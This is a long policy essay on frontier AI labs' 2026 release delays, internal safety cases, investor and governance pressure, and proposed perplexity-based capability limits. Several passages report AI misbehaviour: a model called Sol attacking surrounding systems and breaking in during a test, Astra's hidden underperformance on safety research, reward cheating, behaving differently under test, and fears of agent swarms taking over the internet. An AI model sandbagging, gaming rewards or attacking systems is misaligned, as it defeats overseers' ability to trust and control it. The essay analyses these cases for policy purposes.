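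A delay of even a few weeks uses up a noticeable part of a typical lead. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI was less than two months ahead of Google and Anthropic in spring 2026, so a four-week delay would have used up more than half of its lead. Rivals did not wait during the summer. Moonshot announced its open-weight Kimi-K3 in July, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that by September OpenAI was releasing models less often than its rivals. But Anthropic was slowing some of its own work over the same weeks, which must have made OpenAI's delay easier to bear.

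How much time the company loses depends on what it holds back. If it postpones only a release, its researchers can keep improving the next model, and the company can make up some of the time later. If it pauses training, the next model is late as well. OpenAI's new monitoring is a more permanent safety tax, since it adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to updating it). If the length of a training run depended entirely on inference computing, and OpenAI bought no more of it, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks.

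These delays are encouraging, but there were only a handful, at two companies within a few months. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume, and most of the delays followed public incidents. According to TechSpot, little more than a week before OpenAI's August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come before any loss of control.

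GPT-6.1 comes closest to meeting that request. OpenAI held it back because of its own researchers' concerns, and there was no public incident involving the model. But OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show restraint.

No company has yet faced the hardest case, holding back a major new model for six months while a rival sells something better. A company that can wait four weeks for a monitoring system may not be willing to wait half a year for research that might fail. The faults that most threaten a generational plan, such as scheming, seem likely to require the longer delay.

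### Releases that nobody delayed

Delays are easier to notice than failures to delay. If OpenAI held back three models in a year, the public couldn't tell whether only those three had serious faults or whether it had released seven others that did too. To judge whether a company's standards held, outsiders would need to know which faults it found before release, how serious it thought they were, and whether anyone recommended waiting. Companies publish some test results, but rarely the arguments among the people deciding whether to release.

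Problems discovered after a release partly show whether safety standards held. After the Hugging Face incident, when Sol was already on the market, OpenAI built the test in which the model so often attacked surrounding systems. The company believes its product safeguards would have prevented the incident, so releasing Sol may still have been reasonable. But it apparently did not measure the model's strong tendency to attack such systems until something had gone wrong.

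Two months after releasing Astra, which it called its most aligned model, OpenAI disclosed the model's hidden underperformance on safety research. The fault posed little immediate danger to customers, so it might not have justified a longer delay. But it is one of the most important things for a developer to know if it wants Astra to help align the next model. The tests OpenAI reported before the launch concentrated on cyberattacks and unauthorised actions.

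Unnecessary delays are hard to identify too. Astra might have been just as safe on 7 August as on 3 September. Without some estimate of both kinds of mistake, no one can tell whether the companies' standards are too strict, too loose or about right.

### Deciding before training continues

On the day it held back GPT-6.1, OpenAI also proposed making such decisions during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how much risk an activity carries. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI training an aspiration, because models gain unexpected abilities as they grow and an argument about them cannot yet be as rigorous as one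 about an aircraft.

Work on AI safety cases has usually concerned release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea to a model that is still in training and may never reach customers.

The reporter 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a safety procedure that OpenAI has begun to introduce internally. The training team writes a plan for training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. The plan has to cover attempts by the model to earn rewards by cheating, and signs that it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. A colleague from outside the team then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the team's argument and independently estimating the risk, and the team has to respond.

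Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run, the single-veto rule would stop it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% if two of them had to agree. But if each reviewer wrongly objected to one safe run in ten, the rule would also stop about 27% of safe runs, and colleagues would soon press the reviewers to object less. In practice, the three have the same employer and see much of the same evidence, so they would tend to miss the same things.

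Once a run begins, training stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a new problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relied on that safety case. Senior leaders are accountable for the safety case, and it counts in their performance reviews.

This moves the decision away from the moment when saying no is hardest. Just before a release, the company has already paid for the training, customers are expecting the model, and the cost of each week of delay is obvious. Earlier in training, the company has spent less, has announced nothing, and can still change the method. An earlier decision also covers dangers that arise before a release decision. The July break-in happened during a test, before the company had any release to approve, and staff often start using a model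 well before customers do.

However, training has its own deadlines. Idle computers are expensive, and a company that is behind will want to start its next run as soon as it can. There is also less to test early in a run, since the abilities that matter most may not have appeared yet. Companies therefore have good reason to review a run repeatedly, as OpenAI proposes to do, and to decide separately whether to release the model.

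A one-shot developer could use the same procedure during its closed design period, because the procedure doesn't require a product launch. Reviewers would then have regular chances to stop the work, which a plan with a single handoff otherwise lacks. But the developer would be writing its most important safety case, the one for the successor, without having seen how earlier safety cases held up in use.

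## What do investors ask of each plan?

OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to hold models back in 2026 partly because customers kept paying for older ones. A one-shot developer has no such income during the closed design period, when it still has to pay its staff and run expensive computers, and it has no working successor to show its backers until the end. A generational developer can pay for safety work out of sales, but that work then depends on continued sales.

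### Paying for years without a product

Investors in a one-shot plan would be buying a chance of an enormous prize. Suppose they want a yearly return *r*, the developer needs *T* years, and the chance of success is *p*. If the developer succeeds, the investors' shares must be worth at least

(1 + *r*)^*T* / *p*

times what they paid. With a return of 30%, three years of work and a one-in-four chance, that is about 9 times. If the work takes five years, it is about 15 times.

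Superintelligence could be worth far more than that, so the required return is probably not the main obstacle. Keeping investors confident that the plan is working is harder, because they usually provide money in rounds and can stop after any of them. A developer that needs four rounds and has an 80% chance of getting each one has a 41% chance of getting all four.

Most companies reassure investors with sales figures. A one-shot developer could instead show them parts of the design, which few could judge, or demonstrate the contained AI. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also remind investors that the company had something it could sell immediately.

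### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The nearest real test is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) recounts that SSI promised to go straight to safe superintelligence, without intermediate products or short-term commercial pressure.

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了* (2026). In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Its valuation had risen more than sixfold even though, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) points out, it had no product, revenue or published research.

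By July 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion. That month the chip maker Nvidia made a further investment, which press reports put at $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI as saying that its research was now "worth scaling" and that the money would increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

Sutskever's reputation explains some of the investors' patience. Nvidia also saw some of SSI's secret research before investing, according to 余. A one-shot developer could reassure its backers by showing them its research too, but each backer who saw it could leak it.

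Sutskever has moved away from the original promise. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that even a straight path to superintelligence would include a gradual release, and that he now put more weight on deploying AI in stages. His practical reason was that the work might take a long time. He also argued that engineers have made aircraft and software safer mainly by using them and fixing the failures they noticed. This is close to the argument for a generational plan.

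By August 2026, some of SSI's investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes this as an estimate, and lists Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia among the investors. One investor, Gavin Baker, had said publicly that SSI would release its first model that month, but there seems to have been no public release by early December. The reports of pressure are weak evidence that investors changed the plan, because Sutskever had changed his mind at least nine months earlier, and mostly for other reasons. Globes also reported that SSI turned down an attempt by Meta to buy it.

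SSI's approach is not quite a one-shot plan. The company has not said that a contained AI will design a safe successor, and its researchers appear to be working on superintelligence directly. More importantly, SSI had no frontier model when it started, so it had no sales to give up. A one-shot developer would already have an AI that customers wanted, and would have to refuse to sell it for months or years. Investors' patience with SSI is therefore only limited evidence that they would accept such a refusal.

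### Paying for safety out of sales

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models, but sales do not always cover the cost of developing new ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $21 billion in three months. All the money SSI has raised, including Nvidia's reported $5 billion, would cover that spending for about seven weeks.

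OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the quarter when it slowed work on Astra and paused training. Growth then stopped, at least for a while. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI, however, says it is growing rapidly.

The flat period began around when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. If revenue had kept tripling each year, it would have grown by about 20% in those two months, to an annual rate of $60 billion. By the end, the shortfall would have been about $800 million a month. But rivals were releasing new models over the same period, and few companies can keep tripling their revenue. The missing upgrade may explain some of the slowdown, or very little.

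Anthropic is in a stronger position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Mowshowitz writes that growth had still slowed, partly because customers disliked some of Anthropic's recent models.

These figures suggest that the idea that customers pay for safety under a generational plan is fully true only of a profitable company. If a company loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, its investors also pay for much of the safety work, and they have to keep believing that future sales will be far larger.

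### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion before it went public (Fiegerman, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, 2026). It listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, bringing Anthropic's value to about $1.75 trillion.

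Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a form called an S-1 describing its business and its risks. In its S-1, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also warns that these models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop, validate and put in place safety measures. Shareholders therefore know that the company's commercial aims may conflict with its safety work.

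Investors know less about how Anthropic would resolve the conflict. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's position as accepting outside evaluators on its own but slowing its frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In November, an Anthropic spokesperson went further, telling Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

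Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, as the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Yet Amodei wants laws to limit the speed of this process. Anthropic can consistently ask for a rule that binds everyone while competing without one, but shareholders who invested because of this plan have been led to expect acceleration.

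### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three interests that its directors have to balance:

- the financial interests of shareholders
- the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit

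This duty protects directors legally if they delay a model, but it does not require a delay, since they could conclude that a quick release struck a fair balance.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. Kingston answers "Kinda" when asked whether the Trust elects a majority as Anthropic had promised.

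The founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. Large business partners mostly hold shares with almost no votes. Outside investors therefore have little chance of taking over the board to speed up releases.

But the Trust may not restrain the company much either. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. One of them is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, their main remedy would be to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. That could easily take longer than the few weeks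 between a worrying test and a planned release.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%.

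Investors had pushed OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, for example, could have cut its 2025 investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not done so by the end of the year. This is fairly good evidence that investors influenced OpenAI's governance, although it concerns the company's structure and not a decision about a model.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

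On paper, the committee is a more direct check than Anthropic's Trust because it can stop a particular model. There is no public sign that it has done so against the wishes of OpenAI's executives. The 2026 delays appear to have come from the company's staff and leadership, who also have to fund a loss of nearly $11 billion a quarter.

### How investor pressure could reach a safety decision

Investors would be more likely to put pressure on a safety team through its managers, who set budgets and launch dates with the company's finances in mind, than by asking the team directly to approve a model. This could happen in at least five ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

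**Valuation.** Investors pay for a share of future profits, so a delay that reduces those profits lowers the value of the company. If a delay of *T* years only pushes all future profits back, and investors discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, the company loses a fraction

1 − e^(−*rT*)

of its value. At a rate of 10%, a six-month delay costs about 5%, or $85 billion for a company worth $1.75 trillion. If rivals also take a tenth of its business permanently, the loss is about 14%, or $250 billion. Executives who expect a loss of that size have an obvious reason to ask whether six months could be three.

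Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. So far this is evidence of a motive, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and Anthropic slowed some of its training while both were preparing to go public, when they had the most reason to impress investors.

Executives may also find it hard to tell how a delay affects their company's share price, because the price can swing so widely. Fortune reports that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. That rise from the offer price is worth more than $600 billion, several times the estimated cost of a six-month delay.

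AI companies sign contracts for computing power years in advance, but their customers can cut back quickly. Mills puts Anthropic's commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some contracts require minimum payments however little computing Anthropic needs. Missing certain payments could also put it in default on other agreements, force it to repay debt early, and cut off its access to computers that its safety researchers also use.

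Suppose a company's contracts require it to pay $8 billion a month, and it has monthly sales of $10 billion. If it loses 30% of its sales during a delay, it is short by $1 billion a month. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and could cover such a gap for more than ten years. A one-shot developer with the same contracts and no sales would use up $131 billion in about 16 months. It would probably sign smaller contracts because it would serve no customers, but the design work might need a lot of computing.

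There is no public evidence that a payment due under a contract has changed a safety decision. Anthropic has enough cash to make this unlikely for now. But that cash covers only about a sixth of what the company has committed to pay, so the pressure will grow if revenue falls short of what it expected when it signed the contracts.

Backers can also attach conditions to their money. *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction that the share-trading company Augment published before the filing became public, puts Amazon's commitment at up to $33 billion, part of which depends on milestones. If those milestones are commercial, a delayed model could delay the money too. A one-shot developer could try to negotiate milestones based on safety research, but it would need a backer who could tell whether it had met them.

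Employees at AI companies often own shares, so a fall in value costs them money too. This contributed to Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, after the board dismissed him for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They had been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors also wanted Altman back, and the board gave way within five days. Globes credits the investors with reinstating him.

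The episode showed that a board with full legal authority may be unable to use it if staff and investors jointly oppose its decision. A trustee or committee member who wanted to stop a valuable model today would have good reason to consider that risk. The board was not deciding whether to release a model, however, and money was not the only motive for opposing it, since many employees were loyal to Altman or feared that the company would collapse.

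**Board appointments.** Investors in private companies often get seats on the board, where they can question delays directly or replace an executive who keeps proposing them. The founders' share largely prevents this at Anthropic, as does the Foundation's right to appoint directors at OpenAI. A one-shot developer would need similar protection before it accepted any money, because the protection would be hard to get later, when the developer had no income and needed another round from the same investors.

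**Lawsuits.** Shareholders could sue a company for holding back a profitable model, though they would probably lose if the company were a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance profit against other interests. They meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that no person of sound judgment would approve. To sue over this duty, shareholders of a listed company need 2% of its shares, or $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares, so many funds could sue.

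Under the same rule, members of the public cannot sue directors for putting profit ahead of the public benefit, even if a release might harm them. Shareholders can sue, but they are the least likely to object. No investor lawsuit is known to have changed a decision about releasing a frontier model. The threat of lawsuits may mainly affect what companies say, because shareholders can also sue over misleading statements. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to discourage firm promises about release dates or safety.

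### What employees fear

In November 2026, people with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees of frontier companies also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. Both companies described real restraint, but neither addressed the employees' worry about what would happen if safety required much greater sacrifices.

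These fears don't prove that investors have overruled a safety decision. The employees were anonymous, and Mills does not describe any case of executives releasing a model for financial reasons against their safety team's advice. Still, the employees see more of the companies' internal arguments than outsiders do. Many presumably own shares and would lose money if the companies did what they want, which makes their concern more credible.

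Employees' willingness to speak out also complicates the argument about staff shares. In 2023 OpenAI's employees helped reverse a decision by the board, and in 2026 some of them wanted the company to slow down. A developer that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers may find their objections harder to ignore than its shareholders'.

### When investors make safety easier

Selling to thousands of customers and shareholders can protect a developer from its backers, because it can lose several buyers and still have enough money. A developer funded by two large investors has to satisfy both. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* makes this point about Anthropic's stock market listing, which reduces the company's reliance on Google and Amazon. The founders keep a majority of the votes, so the new shareholders cannot easily impose demands in the old backers'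 place. They can sell their shares, but Anthropic keeps the money it raised from them.

Anthropic has also given up business without losing its investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes its dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic would not agree to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

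In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount its shares, particularly if disputes like this one drew attention to it. Any discount did not prevent Anthropic from completing the largest IPO on record five months later. The case supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But refusing one customer is easier than delaying a model for all of them, and the refusal did not help any rival build a better model.

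Shareholders have their own financial reasons to want caution. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says an incident could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and a loss of trust among business customers. Anthropic has an unusual amount to lose because safety is central to its brand. Insurance may not help much. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

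Investors have good reason to care about faults that would cause a scandal or a lawsuit. This incentive works less well for the worst outcomes, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.75 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most 17.5% of the cost. Shareholders also have little reason to pay for research into a danger that might appear years after they sell.

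A large fund that owns shares in many companies, including most of the leading AI developers, gains little when one developer takes customers from another, but it loses money if an AI disaster damages the whole economy. Such a fund might reasonably prefer that all the developers slow down together. There is no evidence yet that funds have used their influence this way, and Anthropic's founders could outvote funds that tried.

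## Could agreements among rivals, or laws, buy the time?

A company that slows down alone loses some of its lead, but it keeps the whole lead if its rivals stop for the same length of time. In autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies began asking for shared rules that would slow them all.

A badly chosen rule can still erase the leader's advantage. Suppose no company may exceed a set capability limit until safety research reaches a milestone. The leader reaches the limit in March and stops, and a rival six months behind reaches it in September. If regulators raise the limit in December, the two companies resume with equal capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, evenly matched competitors take no precautions at all, so a limit could provide time now but make the race more dangerous afterwards. A rule that makes every company wait equally long after each new model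 roughly preserves the gaps between them.

An agreement or a law needs something measurable, someone to check the measurements, and consequences for violations. Without checks and consequences, a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has the same reason to hurry as before.

### Amodei's steps and principles

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June 2026 call by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for independent testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Under his proposal, governments could block or reverse a release if testers found unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three.

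By September, Amodei also wanted to slow development itself. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The break-in at Hugging Face was the other reason. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The September plan has three steps:

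1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

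Anthropic could take the first step alone and immediately committed to it. Amodei did not propose halting training. He wrote in November that a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

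- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
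- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these. If a company produces a new frontier model every 60 days, a 60-day wait could stretch that cycle to as much as 120 days, and a 90-day wait to 150. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. But the wait would matter more as AI took over more of the work. Even if AI could do everything else instantly, a company that had to wait 60 days with each new model could complete only about six generations a year.

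Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it immediately. This gives safety researchers a short head start with each model, but a 14-day wait would still permit 26 generations a year, so it would do little against the runaway process Amodei fears.

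The company has taken bigger steps too. According to Parekh, it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls these measures experiments and has not promised to make them permanent. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so shareholders apparently did not mind a delay of this length.

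### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

A capability threshold needs a measure of capability. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one that OpenAI already tracks. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss on a passage of *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is why some people call the loss "log-perplexity". At a loss of 0.90 the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and at 0.70 about 50%.

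Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, regardless of how much of the research AI does. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but does not know what they will be. He expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well at the same time. Under the proposal, developers would therefore commit not to cross a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning.

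Loss has an advantage over training compute as a measure because it also reflects better algorithms. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A legal threshold at 10^26 would have missed them, including some that advanced the frontier.

The limit would have to come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's 0.02-wide window at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. The test set is small and comes from OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI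 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

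Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on Pachocki, who at least gives a range of numbers, but OpenAI has not yet promised to stop at any of them.

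### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

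| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is about eleven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI uses. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

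Over a longer period the gap is even wider. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If regulators had set a limit in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and little else at OpenAI before 2026. The company developed reasoning models and coding agents during that time.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to pretrain smaller models and do more reinforcement learning on them. That could make alignment worse, since OpenAI found that Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research grew during reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods.

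Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models harder to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company's system splits the passage into 125 tokens and another's into 150, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make its models look closer to any limit than they are. OpenAI employees answered that the correction is not difficult. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this particular distortion.

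Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite and it satisfies any lower limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a company might find subtler ones. It could also change its training objective for good reasons and accidentally make the measure unreliable.

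Larsen and colleagues worry more about an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. Suppose a limit holds for a year while training methods improve at half their usual speed. When the limit ends, a company can apply six months of improvements at once. The limit has still delayed AI by six months, but the next model may be much more capable than the last. That is a problem for a generational plan, which relies on small steps between models. Someone could also steal the unused methods, or a company could break the limit and catch up quickly. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce the jump, and Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining methods.

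They nevertheless support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. An incomplete limit still slows part of AI development, and companies could add to it later. But they think it's plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent the most important step.

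Kaplan would replace a single limit with a combination of measures, which Faisal lists: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the results. These measures are closer to what people worry about than loss is, but some are hard to measure. Estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so if a law set the limit at 2, nobody could say with confidence whether the company had exceeded it.

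### What is already in force

Independent evaluators have started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has given six METR staff employee-like access. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

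Under these arrangements, evaluators can check but cannot stop a training run or a release. Their main leverage is publicity, and the companies keep some control over that. This control can be substantial, as when Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has slightly broader coverage. Amodei says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says the companies agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety, and suggests that discussing perplexity could help. An agreement to develop standards is useful, but Altman's suggestion implies that the companies have not yet agreed on a measure, let alone a limit.

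The US government has not endorsed slowing down. Parekh says that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. The accord shows that the administration will support some safety standards, but Amodei's waiting period and thresholds would need a law that Congress has not passed.

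Talks with China have produced less. In September, around a state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline can help two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country trains or let one inspect the other's data centres. The same month, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards, which would be a larger step.

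The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, 3% of a year's revenue is about $2 billion. By the estimate in the discussion of investors, a six-month delay would cost its shareholders about $85 billion, so a fine alone would rarely persuade a company to delay. The threat of losing the European market would be much stronger.

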